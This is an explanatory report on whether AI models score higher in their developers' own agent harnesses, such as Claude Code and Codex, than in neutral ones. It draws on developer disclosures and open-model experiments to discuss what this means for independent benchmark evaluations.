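# Do AI models work best in their developer's own agent software, and what does that mean for independent evaluations?

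## What a harness is, and what it would mean for a model to be fitted to one

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it. The model only takes in and produces text, so to repair a program or search a set of documents, it needs software that passes it the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and stops when the work is over. Engineers call that software a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. The companies that develop the most capable models now ship their own harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code for its Claude models and OpenAI's Codex for its GPT models. Outside researchers who measure what these models can do often use a much simpler harness that they wrote themselves or took from a public project.

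An agent's score therefore measures a model and a harness together. If a model works best in its developer's harness, independent tests that use a different harness may understate its abilities, and the amount may differ between developers. It is hard to establish whether this happens and why, because a higher score in the developer's harness can have several causes and most tests cannot separate them.

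### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, an example from Anthropic's documentation. The harness first assembles a prompt from the programmer's request, standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of every tool the model may use. The model responds with a tool call, in this case a command that runs the tests. It cannot run anything itself, so the harness executes the command, appends the output (three failures) to the conversation and queries the model again. The model now requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. With both in the conversation, it requests an edit to auth.ts and another run of the tests, and this time all three pass. Its next response reports the fix and contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

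Small settings in the harness can decide whether a model completes a task. Anthropic notes that a cap of two turns would have stopped this run before the edit. The model would then have failed the task.

Each tool has a schema that fixes its name, its arguments and the format in which the model must call it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, shows the schema of the basic Codex tool. The tool is called "shell", and it takes a working directory, a time limit and a command written as a list. The tool that does the same job in Claude Code is called "Bash".

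The prompt grows with every step, because the harness sends the whole conversation so far each time it queries the model. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) in one query. This limit is called its context window, and long tasks can exhaust it. When the conversation nears a threshold, Codex and Claude Code replace the history with a condensed version, and the model continues from there. Anthropic warns that this process, called compaction, can lose instructions from early in the conversation.

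Claude Code and Codex are both essentially loops of this kind. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context the model sees. METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of frontier models, reports that Claude Code can start subagents to search a codebase or plan next steps, and that Codex has a more sophisticated file-editing tool than a plain loop does. METR also says that both give the model elaborate instructions, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

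The plain loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text that changes nothing outside the conversation, an action calls a tool, and an observation is the tool's result. In the version for answering questions, the only actions were to search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. Evaluators now use the name ReAct for almost any simple loop in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again.

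mini-SWE-agent is a loop of that type for programming. It comes from the team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from software projects on GitHub, in which the project's own tests decide whether a repair works. The model gets a single tool, a command line, and the harness does nothing to manage the context. The maintainers of SWE-bench run every model in it when they want to compare the models themselves. The contrast with the commercial products is large. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the system prompt and tool definitions that each harness sends with every step, and found about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

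Claude Code is the native harness for Claude models, and Codex is the one for GPT models. ReAct and mini-SWE-agent are neutral, since neither was built for one particular developer's models.

### Why a model might score higher in its native harness

The question is whether a model scores lower in a neutral harness than in its native one because the model and its native harness have been fitted to each other. A gap between the two scores isn't enough to tell, because it could arise in at least four ways.

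The native harness may be better for every model. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran two models through five general-purpose harnesses on the same 350 programming tasks. OpenClaw, an open agent that people also use for browsing and office work, came first with both models. A developer with a large engineering team could well have built the best harness available, and a rival's model would gain from it too.

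The engineers may also have tuned the harness to this particular model. Bolin writes that Codex ships with different instruction files for different models, so changing the model changes the system prompt. METR likewise describes Claude Code and Codex as explicitly optimised for their respective model families. This kind of tuning changes only the software, not the model.

Or the developer may have trained the model in the harness. In post-training, which follows the first large run on text, developers have the model attempt tasks with tools and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Those attempts have to take place in some harness, and if it is the native one, the model gets practice with that harness's tools and working habits and none with anybody else's. An early study by Yao and colleagues shows that practice can change which format works best. When they only prompted smaller versions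 of Google's PaLM model to follow the ReAct pattern, ReAct did worst of the four methods they compared. After they fine-tuned the models on 3,000 successful examples, it did best, even though the rival methods got comparable training. The study doesn't show whether a model trained in one format gets worse at another, which is what an outside evaluator would worry about.

The last possibility, and perhaps the easiest to overlook, is that somebody connected the other harness badly. Zheng and colleagues measured an extreme case by running GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw with two different adapters. SWE-bench scores a patch, which is a file listing the lines to remove and the lines to add, and OpenClaw does not normally produce one. With a minimal adapter, which asked the model to write the patch as text in its final answer, OpenClaw solved 67 of 350 tasks (19.1%). With a full adapter, which let the model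 edit the files and then used the Git version-control software to generate the patch, it solved 257 (73.4%). A patch can fail to apply if its line numbers or surrounding text are wrong, and 69.1% of the patches from the minimal adapter could not be applied, compared with under 1.5% from the full one.

The two adapters also differed in their prompts and in how they prepared the workspace, and Zheng and colleagues warn against crediting any single component. Each figure also comes from a single run. But most of the 54-point gap almost certainly came from patches that failed to apply. Only about 108 of the minimal adapter's patches applied, and 67 of those, roughly 62%, solved the problem. An evaluator who saw only the 19.1% could easily have concluded that OpenClaw, or GLM 5.1, was poor at programming.

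Of these causes, only tuning and training count as fit. Together they make up co-adaptation, in which engineers adjust the harness to the model, training adjusts the model to the harness, and the two end up working better together than either does with a substitute. Fit is harder for evaluators to deal with than the other causes, because no single harness lets every model perform at its best. If the native harness is simply better, by contrast, an evaluator can use it, or copy its best parts, for every model under test. If a connection is faulty, the evaluator can repair it.

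### A test for fit

Testing for fit takes two models and two harnesses. Call the models A and B and their native harnesses a and b, and write S(A,a) for the percentage of tasks that model A solves in harness a. The quantity of interest is the interaction:

[S(A,a) − S(A,b)] − [S(B,a) − S(B,b)]

The left bracket holds what model A gains from harness a over harness b. The right bracket holds what model B gains from the same swap. If harness a is better by the same number of points for everyone, that number appears in both brackets and the subtraction removes it. Differences in ability between the two models drop out within each bracket. What remains belongs to the pairings. The following scores are invented:

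| | Harness a | Harness b | a minus b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 54 | +6 |
| Model B | 55 | 57 | −2 |

Model A scores 6 percentage points higher in harness a than in harness b, and model B scores 2 points lower, so the interaction is 6 − (−2), or 8 points. Averaged over the two models, harness a is 2 points better than harness b. The average home advantage, which is the gain from running in the developer's own harness, is 4 points, half of the interaction. Model A's difference of 6 is the 2 points for the better harness plus the 4-point home advantage, and model B's difference of −2 is the same 2 points minus the 4 it loses outside its own developer's harness.

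An evaluator who had tested only model A would have only the top row, and couldn't tell from it what caused the 6-point gap. If model B had scored 61 in harness a and 55 in harness b, the interaction would be zero, and harness a would just be the better product. If model B had scored 50 in harness a and 56 in harness b, the interaction would be 12 points, and the whole gap would be home advantage.

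A comparison between a native and a neutral harness on one model has the same problem. The model may score higher in the native harness because of fit, because that harness is better in general, or because the neutral one lacks something any model would need. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office-work agents, native harnesses led OpenClaw by 2 to 29 points, but the lead largely disappeared once both sides received the same written skills and instructions. The formula works with a neutral harness in place of b only if someone also runs a second developer's model in both harnesses.

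Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generalise the idea to any number of models and harnesses in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. When every model is run in every harness, they split the variation in scores into a part due to the model, a part due to the harness and an interaction between the two. They also consider it legitimate to run every model in one fixed harness, but the resulting ranking holds only for that harness. Such a test cannot reveal an interaction, however many models it includes.

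### Why an interaction does not prove that training caused it

Fit would produce an interaction, but so do other things. In the figures of Zheng and colleagues, moving from a bare-bones harness called GenericAgent to OpenClaw raised GLM 5.1 from 63.1% to 73.4%, a gain of 10.3 points, and raised the smaller Qwen 3.6-flash from 38.6% to 66.0%, a gain of 27.4. By the formula, that is an interaction of about 17 points. It could arise without fit, since a weaker model may just need more help from its harness, while a stronger one has less room to improve. An interaction is harder to explain this way when each model does best in its own developer's harness, as in the invented table, than when both models do better in the same harness and differ only in how much.

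Even a reversal of the ranking can come from a technical detail of the harness. Liu and Han compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a fuller open-source harness, on 445 SWE-bench tasks. OpenCode trailed by 9.2 points with the model Qwen3.8-27B but led by 1.8 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The interaction, which is the difference between those two results, is therefore 11 points, more than in the invented example, although neither harness is native to either model. On a separate set of 45 hard tasks, OpenCode's lead with the DeepSeek model was 14 points. The likely cause of OpenCode's deficit with Qwen is a limit on the length of a single response. OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue after the limit cuts it off, and 34 of its attempts ended that way, all but one in failure. When Liu and Han raised the limit and repeated the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts,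 a change in the expected direction but not a statistically significant one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a harness requiring the model to check its own work will help an overconfident model more than a cautious one, whatever harness either model trained in. Tests that run a model in a rival's harness can also mislead, because they often require an extra layer of translation between the two. Claude Code, for instance, reaches other developers' models through a compatibility layer. If such a layer drops or garbles something, the model loses points and the result looks just like a home advantage.

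An interaction shows that the pairing of model and harness matters, but the cause could be engineers' tuning, a faulty connection or training. To show that training is the cause, someone has to train copies of one model in different harnesses and test every copy in all of them. Outsiders can do this with open models, whose weights anyone may download and train further, but not with Claude or GPT.

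### Chance

Scores vary from run to run, although everything above assumes they are stable. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model in the same harness may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason and colleagues, whom Liu and Han cite, ran unchanged setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, and found that a single setup's scores varied by 2.2 to 6 points. Many of the harness effects that people argue about are no larger than this.

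Liu and Han therefore compare the effects of changing the harness or the model with the effect of rerunning the same model in the same harness on the same tasks. On the 45 hard tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching between Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the harness often matters at least as much as the model, but these results make that look doubtful for these three harnesses.

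Running both harnesses on the same tasks helps because the difficulty of each task then cancels out. The information about the gap comes from tasks that are passed with one harness and failed with the other, and there are typically about six of these among 45 tasks. Even if all six favoured the same harness, two equally good harnesses would produce a split that lopsided once in 32 tries, which is barely significant by the usual test. Liu and Han calculate that a paired comparison with 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 5 points.

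That is why a gap should be reported with a confidence interval, the range of true gaps that are plausible given the data. A narrow interval around zero is good evidence that two harnesses perform alike. A wide interval that includes zero is evidence of very little, though people often report it as "no difference".

Confidence intervals from a single run can still mislead. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

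An interaction is even harder to measure than a single gap, because it combines four scores and the chance error in each. If the two gaps in the formula have equal and independent error, the interaction's error is about 1.4 times that of either gap. With 445 tasks, the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect is then 5 points for a single gap and about 7 for an interaction, so the 8-point interaction in the invented example would be barely large enough to detect reliably.

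## What developers say about training models for their own harnesses

Only OpenAI and Anthropic know exactly how they trained GPT and Claude. Outsiders depend on what the companies disclose in announcements, guides for programmers and occasional remarks by employees.

OpenAI made the most direct disclosure in July 2026, after looking into why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. It found that the benchmark's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the start of long conversations. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and condense the conversation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this setup as "how our models are trained" and also as how they run in ChatGPT and Codex.

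OpenAI had a motive to blame the harness because the score was embarrassing. But its claim about training fits what it had been telling customers since 2025, before it had any such score to explain.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI's first disclosure covered a single tool. *Using GPT-4.1*, its April 2025 guide to that model, includes a file-editing format that OpenAI had trained the model on extensively, and the program that applied the edits during training. A month later, OpenAI (2025) said it had trained codex-1, the model that then powered Codex, with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks "in a variety of environments", but it did not name a harness.

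In November 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* that the model's training now included tasks meant to make it a better collaborator in the command-line version of Codex. The company also recommended its Codex models only for coding "in Codex or Codex-like environments".

Gabriel Chua, a developer experience engineer at OpenAI, went further in February 2026, writing that Codex models "are trained in the presence of the harness" and that the harness, in turn, is shaped around how the model plans, calls tools and recovers from failure. Willison (2026), in *How I think about Codex*, called this the first acknowledgement he had seen from an OpenAI insider that the company trains these models directly for the Codex harness, although the November announcement had come close. Chua gave no details about the training, including how much of it took place in Codex.

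Anthropic makes a narrower claim, about five common tools whose schemas it publishes. The tools run shell commands, edit text files, store notes, and control a desktop or a browser. In *How tool use works*, Anthropic calls these schemas "trained-in" and says it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used these exact tool signatures. It says Claude therefore calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it does with a custom tool that does the same job. Anthropic gives no figures. It does not mention Claude Code there, and any programmer can use the five schemas in their own harness.

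Outsiders often claim more than this. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani (2026) writes that developers now post-train models with the harness in the loop, and that this is why Claude Opus 4.6 feels different inside Claude Code. OpenAI's statements support his claim about post-training for its Codex models. Anthropic's account of Claude covers only the tool schemas, so the rest of his claim about Claude is a plausible inference.

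### Tool names and call syntax

A model that has made thousands of calls to one tool learns its name, its arguments and what its output looks like. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company trained that model primarily with a terminal tool, which let it run any command. Some programmers prefer to offer separate tools, such as one that only lists a folder's contents. OpenAI reports that this generally works well, and works best when the tool's name, arguments and output stay close to those of the equivalent terminal command. OpenAI calls this "in-distribution", meaning similar to what the model was trained on.

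OpenAI's advice also covers details that few evaluators would think about. It recommends cutting very long tool outputs to 10,000 tokens, half from the beginning and half from the end. When the model makes two tool calls at once, OpenAI recommends that the harness list both calls first and then both results.

In an unfamiliar harness, a model is therefore likely to make malformed calls, recover more slowly from errors and favor familiar tools. OpenAI describes how a model may keep running Git through the terminal even when the harness offers a dedicated Git tool. A suitable tool and one line in the prompt stopped this completely. For custom search tools, OpenAI suggests making the results look different from those of the standard search command, so that the model does not fall back into "old habits".

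OpenAI has published one measurement of the effect of call syntax. A harness can pass its tool descriptions through a dedicated field of OpenAI's programming interface, or paste them into the prompt and decode the model's replies itself. OpenAI reports that using the dedicated field raised GPT-4.1's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 2%. That difference is within the ordinary variation between runs of the benchmark.

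The native schema also changes over time. The basic Codex tool that Bolin described takes a command written as a list, but OpenAI has since seen better performance when the command is a single string. In an older version of its *Text editor tool* page, from the time of the Claude 4 models, Anthropic told programmers always to use the tool version that matched their model and did not guarantee that older versions would work with newer models. A harness kept unchanged for years to keep scores comparable may therefore fit each new generation of models a little less well.

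### File edits

The best-documented case of fitting is the format in which a model edits files. OpenAI's models use a tool called apply_patch. Suppose that an agent has to change the length of a login session in auth.ts from 60 seconds to an hour. With apply_patch the model would write something like this:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: auth.ts
@@
 function sessionLength() {
-  return 60;
+  return 3600;
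 }
*** End Patch
```

A minus sign marks the line to remove, a plus sign marks the line to add, and a space marks the unchanged lines that show where the edit belongs. Other harnesses ask for the old text and its replacement:

```
<edit>
<file>auth.ts</file>
<old_code>
  return 60;
</old_code>
<new_code>
  return 3600;
</new_code>
</edit>
```

Claude's text editor works on this second principle. The command for it in the current version of Anthropic's *Text editor tool* is str_replace ("string replace").

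Neither format uses line numbers, but they differ in what the model must get right. The program that OpenAI published with GPT-4.1 rejects the whole patch if any line starts with something other than a plus, a minus or a space, unless that line is blank or one of the format's own markers. If the program can't find an exact match for the surrounding lines in the file, it searches again, ignoring differences in spacing. String replacement needs no prefixes, but the model has to reproduce the old text accurately.

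A model trained on only one format might make more mistakes in the other. It can still complete the task after a failed edit, because the harness can report the error and the model can try again. Retrying uses time and context, though, and an unclear error report makes recovery harder. In OpenAI's setup for its own GPT-4.1 tests, the tool printed "Done!" after every patch, even one that had failed, and the model had to look for warnings printed above that message.

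OpenAI has kept training its models on the apply_patch format. It strongly recommends using its exact version of apply_patch with GPT-5.3-Codex because it trained the model to excel at the format. OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, whose examples use the current GPT-6 Astra, explains that programmers don't supply a schema for the tool because "the model knows how to construct operation objects".

It is less clear how much the format matters. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* reports that offering apply_patch as a built-in tool, with no description written by the programmer, cut the rate of failed patches by 35%. That could mean a drop from 10% to 6.5%, but OpenAI discloses neither the original failure rate nor the number of edits tested. The test also compared two ways of offering the same tool to the same model, so it doesn't show how well that model would do with string replacement. OpenAI's only evidence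 on string replacement is older and suggests that the format may matter little. It tested GPT-4.1 with two string-replacement formats, including the pseudo-XML shown above, and found that both "had high success rates", again without giving figures.

Osmani nevertheless presents apply_patch and str_replace as an example of overfitting, in which training for one format makes a model worse at others. The blogger dangquan1402, in *Harnesses Aren't Portable*, adds that Claude or Gemini would produce valid apply_patch edits only some of the time. Neither writer provides measurements. OpenAI confirms in its guides that it trained its models on apply_patch. Confirming the other claims would require success rates for several developers' models in both formats, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports in its guidance on these tools.

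### To-do lists and other prompt conventions

In Codex, the model keeps its to-do list with a tool called update_plan, which stores the steps and marks each as pending, in progress or completed. A model trained with such a list might lose track of a long task in a harness without one, such as mini-SWE-agent.

The exact form of the list seems to matter less than having one. OpenAI expects its own version to perform best with GPT-5.3-Codex, but also invites programmers to customise it. The tool of the same name in its GPT-5.1 guide uses different argument names and gives each step an identifier, which suggests that OpenAI does not treat the schema as fixed.

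The corresponding claim about Claude has weaker support. According to dangquan1402, the TodoWrite tool in Claude Code only writes the plan into the conversation, and it is useful only because Anthropic trained Claude to rely on it. The claim about what the tool does may well be right, since a plan can help simply by staying in view. But dangquan1402 gives no source for the claim about training. The five tools that Anthropic calls trained-in don't include a to-do tool, though Anthropic may still have trained Claude on TodoWrite.

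Another convention is the AGENTS.md file, where programmers can leave standing instructions for Codex. Codex inserts each file near the top of the conversation as a user message with a fixed heading, and OpenAI says it trained the model to follow these instructions closely. A different harness might put the same text in the system prompt, or it might never read the file, in which case that training would not help.

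Prompts can also conflict with a model's training. *Future-Proof Coding Agents* (Chen and Fioca, 2025), a talk by two OpenAI employees, describes some programmers who moved to GPT-5 but kept prompts they had written for other models. Those prompts told the agent to inspect every file before making an edit. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 to gather context, so the extra instruction made it inspect far too much, which slowed it down. Shortening the prompt helped. This is an anecdote without measurements, but it raises a concern about testing every model with the same detailed prompt, since an instruction that helps one model can slow down another.

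### Retained reasoning

Before a reasoning model calls a tool, it writes out reasoning that the user normally doesn't see. Suppose the agent repairing auth.ts reads the file, works out that two other functions depend on the line it wants to change, and decides to check both before editing. The visible conversation shows only a request to open another file.

If the harness retains the reasoning, the plan is still available when that file arrives. Otherwise, the model has a record of which files it opened but not why, and has to work out the plan again. OpenAI observed this with GPT-5.6 Sol in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where the model's context included its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once OpenAI retained the reasoning, the model thought for less time before each move and followed more coherent strategies.

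An evaluator can accidentally discard a model's reasoning. With OpenAI's newer Responses API, a harness only has to pass along the previous response's identifier to keep GPT-5.6's reasoning. OpenAI advises programmers who want the best performance not to use its older interface, Chat Completions. The company says this was not the first time a surprisingly low public score turned out to come from a generic harness that dropped the reasoning.

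Losing its earlier reasoning would presumably hurt any agent on a long task, however it was trained, so the fit between model and harness may not explain all of this. Training could make the loss worse, for example if a model learned to leave important conclusions in its private reasoning because it could always see them later. OpenAI's account is compatible with either explanation. To separate them, one would need to test whether a comparable model trained without retained reasoning loses less performance when its earlier reasoning is removed.

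### Compaction

Retained reasoning fills the context window sooner. A harness can make room by compacting the history or by deleting the oldest messages, which OpenAI calls rolling truncation. The ARC-AGI-3 harness used rolling truncation whenever the conversation passed 175,000 characters. According to OpenAI, the model then loses its early observations and spends much of the task with a nearly full window, which can slightly impair its performance.

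With OpenAI's compaction, the harness sends the full conversation to a special address and gets back a shorter one. Part of the shorter version is encrypted, and the harness can include that part in later requests without needing to read it. The model then continues with most of its context window free, and the harness can repeat this as often as the task requires.

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows by condensing its history, and reports that in internal tests the model worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours. OpenAI describes the built-in method as "integrated with the model" and the summaries that programmers used to build themselves as a weaker version of it. The model presumably learns to resume work from a particular kind of condensed history, so it may overlook something or repeat work if a harness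 supplies a home-made summary instead. If the harness does nothing, the task fails when the context window is full.

Such failures would show up only on long tasks. A fix that fits within one context window never triggers compaction, so two harnesses could score the same on a benchmark of short tasks but perform very differently on a job lasting many hours. OpenAI enabled compaction for all the benchmark scores it published with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and ran one of the tests, Terminal-Bench 2.0, in the Codex command-line program. The results don't show how the model would score without that setup.

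### Helper agents

Only outsiders have described training models to use helper agents. In *The Harness Hypothesis*, Vaughan (2026) reports that Codex has eight separate commands for managing helpers, while Claude Code has a single tool called Agent. Drawing on work by Nicolas Bustamante, he argues that post-training builds such interfaces into the model. Osmani also lists the use of helper agents among the skills that developers train this way.

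If they are right, a model moved to the other interface might delegate badly. In a harness without helpers, it would have to do all the searching itself and would fill its context faster. But the different commands don't show what OpenAI or Anthropic used in training, and neither company addresses this in the statements described above.

### Ending a run and addressing the user

A harness has to detect when the model has finished. In the standard loop for Claude, each response includes a stop reason, and the harness continues as long as that reason is a tool call.

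This causes trouble if a model tends to report its progress. A message such as "I've found the bug and will fix it now" contains no tool call, so a simple loop may treat it as the final answer and submit unfinished work. OpenAI warns that asking a Codex model for a plan or status updates can make it stop abruptly. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the company therefore added a `phase` label that marks each message as commentary or the final answer. The harness has to store these labels and send them back with the conversation. OpenAI warns that if it drops them, "significant performance degradation can occur".

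This is the most explicit warning in OpenAI's guidance that a mismatched harness will lower a model's performance, though the company doesn't say by how much. The mistake is easy to make because a harness written before the label existed would probably ignore it, and the evaluator might notice only a lower score. Fixing it takes only a few lines of code and doesn't require Codex.

Prompts also affect benchmark scores. When OpenAI added three short instructions to GPT-4.1's prompt, the model's score on OpenAI's internal run of SWE-bench Verified rose by close to 20%. The instructions told the model to keep going until it had solved the problem, to use its tools rather than guess, and to plan before each tool call. For anyone testing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI recommends asking for more autonomy or for a "non-interactive" mode. Stopping to ask a question may be helpful in ordinary use, but in a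 benchmark nobody is there to answer.

### Exposure in training and loss elsewhere

These disclosures are good evidence that OpenAI trained models with parts of its own harness, and that Anthropic trained Claude on particular tool schemas. They are much weaker evidence that the models do worse in other harnesses. OpenAI mostly says that a particular setup works best, which would be true whether its models did much worse or only slightly worse with other setups. Both companies benefit when programmers adopt their tools, so they have little reason to advertise how well the alternatives work.

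Even so, developers report a good deal of success with other tools. OpenAI says that GPT-5.3-Codex can reliably use dedicated tools in place of terminal commands, and that it has seen custom search and memory tools work well, though they need more tuning. Anthropic says that the vast majority of its customers' tool use involves tools they defined themselves, which gives the company a strong commercial reason to make Claude work well with unfamiliar tool schemas.

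A harness can also fit a model if someone other than the model's developer built it. Chen and Fioca describe how Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, kept its own agent software but made its tools more like those OpenAI's Codex model was trained with. An evaluator could do the same, because the Codex harness is open source.

Osmani cites a result that seems to conflict with his own claim of overfitting. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored far lower in Claude Code than in a custom harness. Training in Claude Code may still have improved the model's performance there, and the custom harness may simply have suited the benchmark better. But that training did not make Claude Code the best harness for the model on this benchmark. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supports its advice with scores for the same model trained with and without its native harness, so how much performance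 a model loses in other harnesses because of that training remains unmeasured.

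## Open models trained in one harness and tested in another

Researchers can measure that loss with open models because they know the training data and can run a model before and after training, both in the training harness and in others. The models are much smaller than GPT or Claude, but these comparisons are the closest anyone has come to a controlled experiment on how well a model fits a harness.

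### Four programming models in four harnesses

Developers of open programming agents usually start from a general-purpose model and fine-tune it on recorded runs of an agent solving real GitHub problems. Almost all of them have recorded those runs in one open-source harness, OpenHands. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four such models, of 30 to 32 billion parameters, and the two Qwen models they were made from outside OpenHands, running SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent.

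The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The numbers in brackets are the gain over the base model in the same harness.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego (from Qwen3-32B) | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA (from Qwen3-32B) | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
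| Nex-N1 (from Qwen3-32B) | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B before fine-tuning | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius (from Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

Only SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained solely on OpenHands runs. SERA came from a different training pipeline, and Nex-N1 was trained on runs in several formats.

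Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused the divergence between harnesses, because each base model's scores vary less than those of any fine-tuned model. That difference is real, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because Qwen3-32B drops from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent even without fine-tuning, and a model that scores low in every harness has less room to vary. The gains from fine-tuning within each harness are a better guide, because they exclude the difficulty that the harness also posed for the base model.

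The Nebius model looks like a clear case of a model fitted to its training harness. Fine-tuning added 24.5 points in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent, a difference of about 18 points. SWE-Lego was also trained only in OpenHands, but it gained 6 points more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. Training in OpenHands evidently doesn't have to make a model perform badly in mini-SWE-agent, so something else about the two models or their training data must matter.

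Both models also kept most of their gains in Claude Code, which neither was trained in. SWE-Lego gained 21.0 points there, compared with 23.6 in OpenHands, and Nebius gained 19.2, compared with 24.5. Differences of 3 to 5 points could easily be chance in single runs. They could also reflect different settings, because Thangarajah and colleagues took the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores from other publications and ran only the other three columns.

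In Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3-Coder-Next, models trained in OpenHands did poorly in SWE-agent, the larger predecessor of mini-SWE-agent, while models trained in SWE-agent did moderately well in OpenHands. How far a skill carries over may therefore depend on which harness the model learned it in.

### Unreadable calls, context limits and weaker problem solving

SWE-Lego had the largest drop in the table, scoring 8.4% in OpenCode, because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode's parser could not read. Most of its runs contained no readable action, so the harness never executed anything. The base model scored 18.4%, so training did lower the result, but the 8.4% doesn't measure SWE-Lego's ability to repair software in OpenCode. A program that translated the calls might recover much of the loss, as the full adapter did for GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, but Thangarajah and colleagues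 report no score with a repaired parser.

SERA and Nex-N1 had a different problem. Their developers trained them with a context window of 32,768 tokens, and Claude Code reserves a fixed 32,000 tokens for output. That left 768 tokens for the prompt, far too few for Claude Code's instructions and tool definitions, so requests failed. The researchers fixed this by rescaling token positions to extend the models' context windows, and the table shows the scores after the fix. SERA's score of 33.4% may still understate its ability, because the fix made it work at lengths it had not been trained on.

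The researchers tried to include Codex, but it stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges and produced no patches, even though their translation layer reported success on every call. They left Codex out of the results, because recording zeros would have put a large but meaningless harness effect in the table.

The remaining drops, such as the Nebius model's 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent, have no known technical fault. The model may have solved problems less well there because it had to do everything through shell commands, in a harness with no planning stage and little structure between turns. But the researchers don't break down its failures, so this explanation is inferred only by ruling out the faults they found, and malformed commands may have caused some of the failures.

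### Whether planning explains the gap

Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that the models have learned their training harness's way of planning. Part of this is explicit, such as when Claude Code has the model write a plan before changing any code. The rest is implicit: how small the steps are, when to stop exploring and start editing, and what to do after a failure. A model trained on one style of planning might do poorly in a harness built around another.

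Their first test gave a model a better plan. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 42.8% of the tasks in Claude Code without a plan, 48.2% after writing its own and 57.8% with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 15-point gain shows that plans matter, but not that poor planning caused the losses in the table, because a stronger model allowed up to 500 turns to explore the code can do much of the diagnosis for the weaker one. In a direct test of that explanation, the Nebius and Nex-N1 models wrote a plan first and gained about 2 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. They had scored 14 and 24 points lower in OpenCode than in OpenHands, so the gain there recovered very little of the loss.

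The proposed remedy is to train the model on planning itself. The researchers ran another open model, GLM-4.7, in Claude Code, had it write a plan and then carry it out, and kept 576 successful runs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on these and tested it in Claude Code and in two harnesses absent from its training:

| Harness | No plan, before training | No plan, after | Own plan, before training | Own plan, after |
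|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (training version) | 42.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 | 55.8 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.6 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 42.4 |

The scores rose in every harness, which Thangarajah and colleagues take as evidence of a transferable planning skill. The trained model did slightly better in a newer version of Claude Code with changed tool schemas, scoring 54.6% without a plan and 57.2% with one, so it had not merely memorised the old version's tools.

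Yet the training widened the gap between harnesses and reversed its direction. Without a plan, the model did 3.2 points better in OpenCode than in Claude Code before training, and 5.2 points better in Claude Code afterwards. It therefore gained 8.4 points more in Claude Code than in OpenCode, which is about the smallest difference a benchmark of this size can reliably detect. The difference shrinks to 5.6 points when the model writes its own plan. This is the study's cleanest evidence of fit between model and harness, because the same researchers ran the same model before and after a known course of training. The model improved much less in OpenCode, so an evaluator who used only OpenCode would have missed most of the improvement.

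It is also unclear whether planning produced the gains. A version trained only on the planning phase reached 53.8% in Claude Code without writing a plan, which the researchers attribute to implicit planning habits. But that phase supplied about 25 training examples per run, and many presumably showed GLM-4.7 exploring the code, so the model also got practice with Claude Code's tools. The researchers acknowledge that they did not train a comparison model on successful runs without plans. Such a model might have improved just as much.

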